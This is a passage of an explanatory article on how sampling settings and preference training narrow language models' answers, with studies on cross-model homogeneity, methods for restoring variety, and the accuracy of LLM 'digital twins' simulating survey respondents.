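| Temperature 1 (the text's own shares) | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
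| Temperature 2 | 39 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 0.279 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 61 | 22 | 17 | 0 | 0.451 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.666 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |

At temperature 0.5, the sampling program raises the probability of an answer that blames streaming from 55% to about 81%. If a thousand people ask why the cinema closed, only about 27 of them read about the flood, compared with 100 if the program had used the model's unaltered probabilities. If the program always picks the most likely answer, everyone reads that streaming was to blame, and the views of 45% of the pages disappear from the answers. A researcher who inspected the model's probabilities would still find that they reflect the range of views in the pages well.

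One practical reason for developers to narrow a model's output is that long texts tend to go wrong otherwise. In training, a model always continues human writing, but in use it continues its own, mistakes included. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the entropy per word of machine text, a measure of its unpredictability, rises as the text gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same when newer base models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. Human writing stayed about equally predictable from start to finish, while the models' writing became steadily less predictable. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model will eventually draw a rare word that it has barely learned to use, and that this word then disrupts the text that follows.

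Making a model larger hardly reduces the error in prose. If the trend Cao and colleagues measured for the newer models continues, reducing the error tenfold would take a model roughly 50 million times as large, though the error falls faster when models write programs. Lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions fixes the problem, but both make the model worse at predicting real human text because they take probability away from unusual continuations. Cao and colleagues prove that a method could in principle fix the problem without making predictions worse, but the one they describe is too slow to use.

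Base models can be too varied in long passages, even though they already converge somewhat on favourite answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both can be true. Across 14 models, a few good continuations received too much probability, followed by a long tail that mixed good and bad ones. A strict sampling cutoff therefore discards many good continuations, while a loose one lets in bad ones.

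### Too uniform or too varied

If learning to predict text makes a model's output resemble its training text, then enough training on human answers should make its answers as varied as people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this idea into a theorem and tested it. They measure variety with the collision ratio. Long answers almost never match exactly, so for those they replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

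Their theorem limits the gap between the collision probabilities of the text, C(p), and the model, C(q):

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p||q)

The proof starts from the fact that a collision is a property of a *pair* of answers. The gap therefore can't exceed the greatest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two distributions of pairs. The two answers in a pair are independent, so the divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, and the gap is at most the square root of the divergence for single answers. In the cinema example, sampling at temperature 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.18, so the gap can be at most 0.43. The actual gap is 0.29.

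A model therefore cannot stay much more uniform than its training text as its loss approaches the minimum. A model that falls short of the minimum can be either more or less uniform than the text. Skobelev and colleagues split the average gap into three terms. Two, the size of the model's typical error and the variation between training runs, always increase uniformity. The third depends on whether the errors tend to raise the probability of answers that are already common, and it can increase or decrease uniformity. A model that gave each cinema explanation 25% would have a first term of 0.125 and a third term of −0.25, so its collision probability would be 0.125 below the text's.

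To see both directions in practice, the team trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For one of the languages, the models started from random settings. Those trained on the least data were too varied, while most of those trained on more data were somewhat too uniform.

The next experiment used real opinions from the World Values Survey and two long-running American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. Skobelev and colleagues asked each of four small chatbots, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, to answer the survey questions as a member of a particular demographic group. They read the probability of each answer directly from each model, so sampling settings did not affect the results. They then calculated how often two of a model's answers would match and compared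 that with how often two real members of the group had agreed.

At first, three of the four chatbots had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The team then trained the models further on respondents' actual answers, which is called *fine-tuning*. After about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey. After training on all the data, which included millions of answers, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. They were slightly higher, between 1.01 and 1.08, for respondents whose answers were not used in training. Training on too few examples could make the ratio worse. The smaller Qwen model began at 0.99 on the General Social Survey, rose as high as 2.22 with a small training set, and returned to 0.99 with a large one.

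The ratio can be 1 even when the opinions differ. If a model gave the flood 55% and streaming 10%, its collision probability would still be 0.375. The smaller Qwen model seems to have had this problem. Its ratio was close to 1 on all three surveys before fine-tuning, yet for a typical question at least 32% of its probability was on the wrong answers. Fine-tuning also reduced the misplaced probability to between 6% and 11% across all the models and surveys.

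In the last experiment, the models wrote Python programs for contest problems, and the team measured how similar the programs' structures were, ignoring names and formatting. A ratio above 1 means the models' programs were more alike than programs that people had submitted successfully. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios were 1.04 and 1.64 for the Gemma models and 0.74 and 0.84 for the Qwen models. After fine-tuning, all four were between 0.91 and 1.01. The finding that the Qwen models were too varied is less reliable than the survey results. Before fine-tuning, only 43% of one model's programs and 14% of the other's were valid Python, and the comparison excluded the rest. The models also ran with different default settings.

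All four models were already chatbots when the experiments began, so the results show that training on human answers can restore variety that a model lacks, but not how much variety pretraining had preserved. The survey models came to resemble the respondents because they were trained on the respondents' answers. In pretraining, p is the developer's selection from the web. If that selection misrepresents people, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to represent them accurately.

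The theorem is also uninformative for long texts. Two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 1. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of only 0.01 per token reaches that limit in 100 tokens. The bound is also weak for open-ended requests, because people's answers to them so rarely match. If two people's metaphors matched once in a thousand pairs, a divergence as small as 0.0025 would still allow the model's metaphors to match up to 51 times as often.

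## How training on human preferences narrows what models say

Pretraining pushes a model to produce answers in the proportions found in its training text, but preference training rewards it for answers that score well. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the best-scoring model gives the more popular one almost every time.

### From raters' choices to new probabilities

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a eulogy. One answer suggests a funny story about the person who died, and another suggests a poem. The developer shows both answers to raters, and 60% choose the story.

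The developer then trains a reward model to give each answer y a score, r(y). Developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater's choice between y and y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that y wins = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Training uses the same kind of logarithmic penalty as pretraining, so the best-fitting scores reproduce the raters' split. If a share p of raters prefer y to y′, the gap r(y) − r(y′) is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the eulogy, the gap is 0.41, which still reflects the 40% of raters who wanted the poem.

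That information largely disappears during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no other constraint, the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, which is a copy of the model from just before this stage (usually a base model that has already learned the chat format). If π stands for the chatbot's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's, the program maximises

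average r(y) − β KL(π||π_ref)

KL is the divergence from the previous section, and β sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best π, multiply each π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1. Call the new distribution π*. A little algebra turns the expression above into

β ln Z − β KL(π||π*)

Only the second term depends on π. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best π is π* itself. Comparing the two answers then gives a result from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*:

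π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Training multiplies the model's original odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In the eulogy example, the raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and 1.5 to the power 10 is about 58. With that power, a chatbot that used to suggest the story and the poem equally often would suggest the story about 98% of the time after training. The table shows the results for other splits, also starting from equal odds.

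| Raters who prefer the first answer (%) | Model gives it at β = 1 (%) | At β = 0.1 (%) | At β = 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 60 | 98 |
| 55 | 55 | 88 | over 99.99 |
| 60 | 60 | 98 | over 99.99 |
| 80 | 80 | over 99.99 | over 99.99 |

The chatbot copies the raters' proportions only at β = 1. At β = 0.01, a 51–49 split, which could easily depend on who happened to be rating, becomes 98–2. Many developers now use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs. DPO has the same best solution, so it amplifies majorities just as much.

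Training can also change which answer is most common. If the reference model suggested the story only 2% of the time, the same 60–40 preference would raise it to 54%. With more than two answers, p is the share of raters who like a given answer best, provided that a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices. If a model gave the four explanations for the cinema's closure in the same shares as the web pages, and raters' favourites split the same way, then at β = 0.1 only about one answer in 65,000 would give an explanation other than streaming.

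A 60–40 split might mean that people have firm tastes and two in five would hate a joke at a funeral, or that nobody minds much and each rater chose almost at random. The reward model receives the same data in both cases, so the chatbot suggests the story 98% of the time either way.

The formula describes the end point of training, but developers run a limited number of steps and can stop well short of it. Few pairs of answers get enough ratings to measure how raters split, so the reward model estimates the split from similar cases. The table therefore can't reliably predict the result for a particular pair of answers, but it shows the direction in which training shifts the model. When Slocum and colleagues trained a small chatbot with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often named the doctor Amelia and repeated the same gender and family relationship.

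### Raters' taste for familiar text

Even when raters agree, a shared preference for familiar text can narrow what a model says. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To see what the bias does, suppose that an answer's score is its real quality plus w times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, where w is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the solution above gives

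π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises the model's original probabilities to the power 1 + w/β and rescales them. If w equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.5. In the cinema example, this raises streaming from 55% to 81%. Unlike a temperature setting, training changes the model itself, so users get the effect even at temperature 1.

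*Verbalized Sampling* looked for the bias in real ratings, using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. The answers in each pair replied to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of w was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These numbers depend on the rating scale and on how the researchers averaged probabilities over tokens, so they can't go straight into the formula. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, though that preference would also push the model towards common phrasing.

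Skobelev and colleagues note that even a perfectly accurate reward model can preserve the raters' bias towards conventional answers, and that collecting more preference data does not remove the effect. In their own fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, training on more human answers brought the models closer to human variety.

Reward models also make errors, and reinforcement learning magnifies them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the averages with scores from six leading reward models and other automatic judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well for answers that people liked about equally and for answers on which raters disagreed most. Some of this drop would occur with any scoring method, because a correlation falls when there is little variation to predict. But if a reward model scores one of two equally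 liked answers 0.4 higher, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by about 55.

### How alike the answers are

These mechanisms should make finished chatbots repeat themselves, and the largest test so far found a lot of repetition. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 of the open-ended requests they had found in real conversations, repeating each request 50 times per model. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

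Models from different companies often gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Scores at the lower end of the range are weak evidence of shared ideas, because answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Identical answers are more striking, though Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people would often give the same answer too if they had to complete the phrase "as busy as a".

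Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models are therefore distinguishable, but it is hard to say whether eight is high without knowing the equivalent number for people in the same test.

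The models compared time to one thing far more often than any other, but they still produced alternatives. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from the original project by what they compared time to, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. There were also dozens of rarer images.

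In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett add the human comparison that the larger study lacks by giving 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. One asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of words in which each word prompts the next, and the third for ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used seven models from different developers, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers, which is 0 if the answers mean the same thing and nearer 1 if they are unrelated.

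| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other, but they were much more like one another. This is why a model can produce little variety overall and still score high for divergent thinking, the ability that Shen and Uzzi (2026) compared on a large scale in *Human versus Machine Creativity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). For example, a model could give the same ten highly unrelated nouns to everyone who asked.

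Some of the gap that Wenger and Kenett found comes from the form of the answers. The distance between lists of uses for objects was 0.46 for models and 0.74 for people. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the distances were 0.71 and 0.85, which halves the difference. The human answers seem sound, since they were about as varied as answers that other researchers had collected in person, mostly before chatbots were common. A more serious limitation is that the 102 people varied in background and age, while each model answered under the same bland instruction to be a helpful assistant. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the top score raised the distance between their lists to 0.58, still well below the human figure.

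Models may also vary less in how they approach a problem. According to the Max Planck Society's *Creativity in Artificial Intelligence*, people and models both sometimes jump between kinds of idea and sometimes work through one kind thoroughly, but models, unlike people, clearly favour one of these approaches in each task.

### Whether the narrowing starts before preference training

These comparisons all used finished chatbots, so they can't show which stage of training made the answers similar. Fortier and colleagues argue that much of the convergence is already latent in base models, and that later training reveals and strengthens it. They gave the same 100 requests to four open models after each stage, starting with *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on example answers before preference training. The table shows the average similarity between a model's answers.

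| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The OLMo models support the argument, because they were already nearly as repetitive after instruction tuning as at the end of training. The Tülu models support it much less. Their scores after instruction tuning, 0.71 and 0.73, are close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, so most of their excess similarity appeared during preference training. In all four models, the ranking of requests carried over, so those that produced the most uniform answers after instruction tuning still did so at the end.

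Fortier and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on metaphors. They trained a base model from Meta on 950 ordinary requests and answers, plus 30 examples of how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the trained model later favoured. The model still clearly favoured certain images, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the favourite image accounted for 39% of the metaphors on a topic.

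They next tried to get the model to use particular images by adding one training example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common image, that image rose to 69% of answers on average. When it used the sixth most common, that image never exceeded 12%. The last set of examples compared everything to food. Time was a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, nostalgia a cupcake from a bakery that had closed, and doubt a piece of sushi left out too long. The model did not adopt any of these comparisons, although it went through the training set about 14 times. It still used the river in 48% of its answers about time.

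This supports the idea that instruction tuning mostly amplifies what is already there, but tuning can also add something new, since the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. The team replies that even one copy is more than some images get, because chatbots also converge on images that never appear in their instruction data. The experiments tested only metaphors, on one fairly small model, with far less data than companies use.

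Some prompts also make base models converge on one answer without further training. The cheerful assistant's greeting that led Meta's base model to produce the river metaphor led OLMo and Qwen base models to produce the thief metaphor, in 85% and 76% of completions. When the prompt included three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of the Meta model's metaphors for time were rivers, compared with 27% after three less familiar ones. A base model therefore seems able to converge on any of several answers, depending on the context.

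A base model may learn what an assistant sounds like partly from earlier chatbots, whose text is now common on the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included more of this text, as Qwen needed less prompting to converge. If so, some of the "latent" convergence may have come from the preference training of those earlier chatbots. Instruction data can also pass on this convergence, since developers often have existing models write the examples. Claude wrote the metaphors in this experiment. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which image would become the favourite, so the favourites are not simply the most common images in human writing.

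The two explanations partly overlap. In the formula for typicality bias, preference training raises the reference model's own probabilities to a power, which amplifies the differences already there. An image with almost no probability, such as the sandwich, becomes rarer still. Under both explanations, then, a chatbot's clichés should often come from its base model. They differ on how narrow a model already is when acting as an assistant, before anyone rates its answers.

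To separate these explanations, researchers could collect pairs of answers that people rate as equally good, and compare the logarithm of the odds between the two answers before and after preference training. If training only passes on earlier convergence, the odds should stay about the same. If typicality bias affects training, all the log odds should grow by a common factor, 1 + w/β. Majority amplification should instead shift the odds towards the more popular answer in pairs where raters are split, whichever answer the model favoured before. To test the role of chatbot text, a developer could pretrain a model only on writing from before 2022 and see whether the cheerful greeting still produces rivers.

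### When one answer is better

Narrowing is often what people want. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps, or what to do after a child swallows bleach, should get the best answer every time. Wenger and Kenett chose creativity tests partly because good models *should* give similar answers to factual questions.

Disagreement between raters can also be noise. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their stories, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of this to random error. Suppose that one answer is better and that raters recognise it 70% of the time. A chatbot that copied their proportions would give the worse answer 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of 7 to 3 become nearly 4,800 to 1, so amplifying the majority preference removes almost all of the raters' errors.

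But the same calculation applies to the eulogy. A developer could tell which kind of disagreement is present by asking the same raters again some weeks later. If most of the people who chose the poem choose it again, they have a real preference that the chatbot will suppress, but if many switch, the split was largely noise.

Similar answers can also contain several views. A chatbot asked how to reduce inequality might list wages, education and taxes every time, giving every user the same answer without hiding any of the main options. Some models already do something like this with metaphors. Of the 750 answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 offered several images. This defence doesn't cover cases where the chatbot has to give a single version, such as writing the eulogy.

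### Ways to restore variety

The correction that Slocum and colleagues propose changes the penalty in the training objective. A divergence has two parts. One punishes the chatbot for writing things that the reference model finds unlikely, which keeps the text sensible, and the other rewards it for spreading its probability over many answers. Standard training gives both the same weight, β. *Soft Preference Learning* gives the reward for variety its own weight, α, and the solution for two answers becomes

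π*(y)/π*(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

At α = 1, the raters' odds are preserved, so a 60–40 preference stays 60–40 if the starting odds were equal. But the power β/α also weakens the reference model's influence. If the reference model makes a sensible sentence a million times as likely as a garbled one, that factor shrinks to about four when β is 0.1 and α is 1, and only the reward model then keeps the text sensible. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings may be one reason quality falls when α is high, and they got the best results with an intermediate value. At α = 0.2, for example, the 60–40 preference becomes 88–12, compared with 98–2 at α = 0.1.

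In their tests on school mathematics, a model with slightly more variety found a correct solution to hard problems within 128 attempts 58% of the time, against 49% for standard DPO. This advantage became less consistent when both models used a better sampling method. On easy problems with a single attempt, the more varied model was right 24% of the time, against 34% for standard DPO. More varied attempts help when something can check the answers, as with mathematics. Most people ask a chatbot once and take the answer they get, so they would lose accuracy without gaining this benefit.

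Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, together with the probability of each. A chatbot that gets a plain request for one joke may tell the same one every time (a coffee files a police report because it got mugged). When it is asked for a list, its most likely response contains different jokes. The table compares the variety of answers from this method, a plain request, and a request for a list without probabilities, using the same total number of answers for each. A score of 100 would mean that the answers had nothing in common.

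| Task | Plain request | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well adds to the gain in these tests, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it made little difference or did harm. In one of its tests, GPT-4o covered about 90% of the known answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 50, and 84% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for several answers also lowered the quality of the writing, especially in smaller models, but asking the model to reason first largely avoided this. A list widens the range of answers people use only if they don't all pick the first item.

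Rewording the request is even easier, and a company can do it in its own instructions without involving the user. But the rewordings Schaeffer and colleagues tried mainly made the most common idea less dominant. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at best, which could be chance, and the share of answers they couldn't assign to any idea roughly doubled. Another approach is to change the language a model reasons in before it answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing several languages widened the range of outputs and covered more cultural knowledge and values.

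Developers can increase variety more directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that train on many valid answers to the same request, keep good but rare answers when choosing preference data, or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. But a model rewarded for surprise may become strange without becoming any more like people. Fine-tuning on people's own answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did with surveys, trains a model to match what people say. Doing this for metaphors or eulogies would require a large collection of examples that developers could trust people to have written themselves.

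## How closely models reproduce the opinions and behaviour of real people

Several start-ups now sell surveys in which a language model plays the respondents. Their products depend on a strong version of the view that AI reflects human thought, in which a model has learned what different kinds of people say, as well as what people say on the whole. Surveys of real people are a good way to test this because they provide many answers from people whose characteristics are known.

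A researcher describes someone who has already filled in a survey to the model, for example as a 58-year-old Methodist from Ohio with two children and a part-time job. The researcher then asks the model to answer a survey question as that person would and compares its answer with the real one. Across the whole sample, the researcher can also compare the averages, the spread of answers and the connections between opinions.

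### Evidence in favour

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 thousands of short descriptions of real participants in American surveys, and called the results "silicon samples". They argued that GPT-3's answers varied with the description much as real groups' answers do, so the model did not have one uniform bias. On this view, the model contains many people's opinions, and the description determines which ones it expresses. GPT-3 was a base model, so preference training had not narrowed its answers.

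Models can also predict how people will react to something new. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants, in which researchers showed different messages to different groups and compared their answers. The team used GPT-4 to simulate participants who saw each message, then calculated the 469 effects that the simulation implied. An earlier version of the work (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), with 476 effects, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. Memory of published results can't fully explain this, since many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended.

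Experimental effects are relatively easy to predict because each is a difference between two averages. If the simulated people are all one point too trusting, whichever message they see, the error cancels out. Predictions are worse when an effect depends on another factor, as when a message persuades the young but not the old. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of such interactions. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes similar work on field experiments, in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies about gender or set outside the West.

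For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gathered 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote each experiment out as text. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 90% of the participants, penalising it only for errors in predicting people's choices. For the other 10%, the resulting model, Centaur, typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made (an average penalty of 0.44 per choice), compared with 56% for Llama (0.58) and 57% for psychologists' specialised models (0.56).

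Centaur reproduced some of the variety in people's behaviour too. In one task, some people repeat whichever choice was rewarded last time, some plan ahead, and others combine the two. When Centaur did the task on its own, its runs included all three approaches. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama in experiments unlike any in Centaur's training data, including one on logical reasoning.

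In the main test, however, Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which made its task much easier than predicting an opinion from a description of the person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that similar behaviour implies similar thinking, and argues that anyone interpreting Centaur's results needs to look closely at the data used to fine-tune it.

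### Digital twins built from 500 answers

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about one real person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an encouraging early result from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built twins from the transcripts. The twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

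The most thorough test so far was less encouraging. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) drew on *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of people who had each spent well over two hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Peng and colleagues created a digital twin of each person by putting their full set of answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then gave 1,784 people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. They preregistered the studies by recording their plans, including the 164 outcomes they would measure, before collecting the data.

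Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
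|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

When people in the original dataset answered the same questions again, they matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of about 0.82. The newer studies asked different questions, so this is only a rough ceiling for them. A model that knows nothing about a person already covers more than half the distance from random answers to 0.82, and giving it the person's 500 answers adds only 0.014. Dividing a model's accuracy by retest accuracy can therefore make the model look better than it is. Toubia and colleagues' twins reached 88% by that measure, but random answers in the newer studies would score about 77%.

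The extra information helped more with the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given the full information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

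The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), about the error you would expect from asking eight to ten people. After a correction for the number of tests, the averages differed significantly from people's in 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164.

Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini, Centaur and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset, but the best correlation was 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. The 2025 preprint of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* gives the same main figures and adds that the models included Gemini 3 Pro. The published version makes it clearer that the team had preregistered the correlation, but not the accuracy measure, the comparisons in the table or the analysis of distortions.

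A low correlation could mean that the model distorts people or that people are hard to predict, and there is good evidence for the second explanation. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same 500 answers, plus up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this program did with about 180 participants' answers, even though they had nobody's answers to the new questions. These results suggest that much of what the twins missed was not in the 500 answers.

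### How a model can get the average right and the people wrong

Suppose a council asks four residents two questions about the closed cinema, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The first is whether the council should buy the building, and the second is how likely they would be to go.

| Resident | Council should buy it | Twin's answer | Would go | Twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
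| Ben | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The twins' average answer to each question exactly matches the residents' average. But their individual answers are off by two points on average, which is no better than answering 4 every time, and the correlation between residents and twins is zero on both questions. The twins answer only 3 or 5, while the residents use the whole scale, so the council would not learn from the twins that Ana is strongly against the purchase and Dev is strongly for it.

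The twins' answers also show a false link between wanting to go to the cinema and supporting its purchase. Among the residents, the two are unrelated. Dev, for example, would rarely go but wants the cinema saved, perhaps for the sake of the high street. Each twin gives the same answer to both questions, so the council would conclude that only filmgoers want the purchase.

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, simulated people who had taken part in three surveys about misinformation. The simulated answers exaggerated the link between believing a false story and sharing it. They also depended too much on a person's attitudes and hardly at all on their social network, which did matter for real people. A campaign that relied on the simulation might focus only on correcting beliefs and overlook people who share false stories because of whom they know.

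Personality tests show the problem as well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared how closely people's and twins' answers to each question on a standard test tracked the trait it is supposed to measure. The results differed for more than half of the questions, and the link was often stronger in the twins, which suggests that real people are less consistent than their descriptions imply.

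Some studies report better results because they use an easier measure. Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations across each person's answers than across different people's answers to the same question. Almost everybody agrees more strongly with "I try to be kind" than with "I enjoy starting arguments", so a model can roughly predict which statements a person will agree with more without knowing anything about that person. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations within people, which is one reason theirs were much higher than those of Peng and colleagues.

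### The five distortions behind the "funhouse mirrors"

Peng and colleagues compare digital twins to the curved mirrors at a fairground because many of the errors were systematic.

They call the most general problem *insufficient individuation*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by 0.175 from those of a model with no information about the person, but by 0.252 from the person's own. Some of the missing variation is a result of good guessing. Someone guessing strangers' heights from their shoe sizes should stay near the average, so the guesses will vary less than the heights do. This is sensible for predicting individuals, but it makes the twins a poor stand-in for a population.

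The second distortion is *stereotyping*. The twins' answers were even closer, at 0.132, to those of a model given only the 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely too heavily on demographics. But the conventional program also gained very little accuracy from the other answers, so those answers may have added little to the demographic facts.

*Representation bias* means that the twins were more accurate for some people than for others. They did better for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and religious habits. For moderates, part of this advantage may come from how accuracy is calculated, because a twin that gives middling answers will be closer to people who do the same.

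The ideological biases are harder to explain as cautious guessing, because they shift answers in a particular direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. When the twins rated the creativity of ideas, they gave lower marks to ideas labelled as human. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that adding detail to descriptions can make simulated answers more progressive, so more information about a person does not always bring the model's answers closer to that person's.

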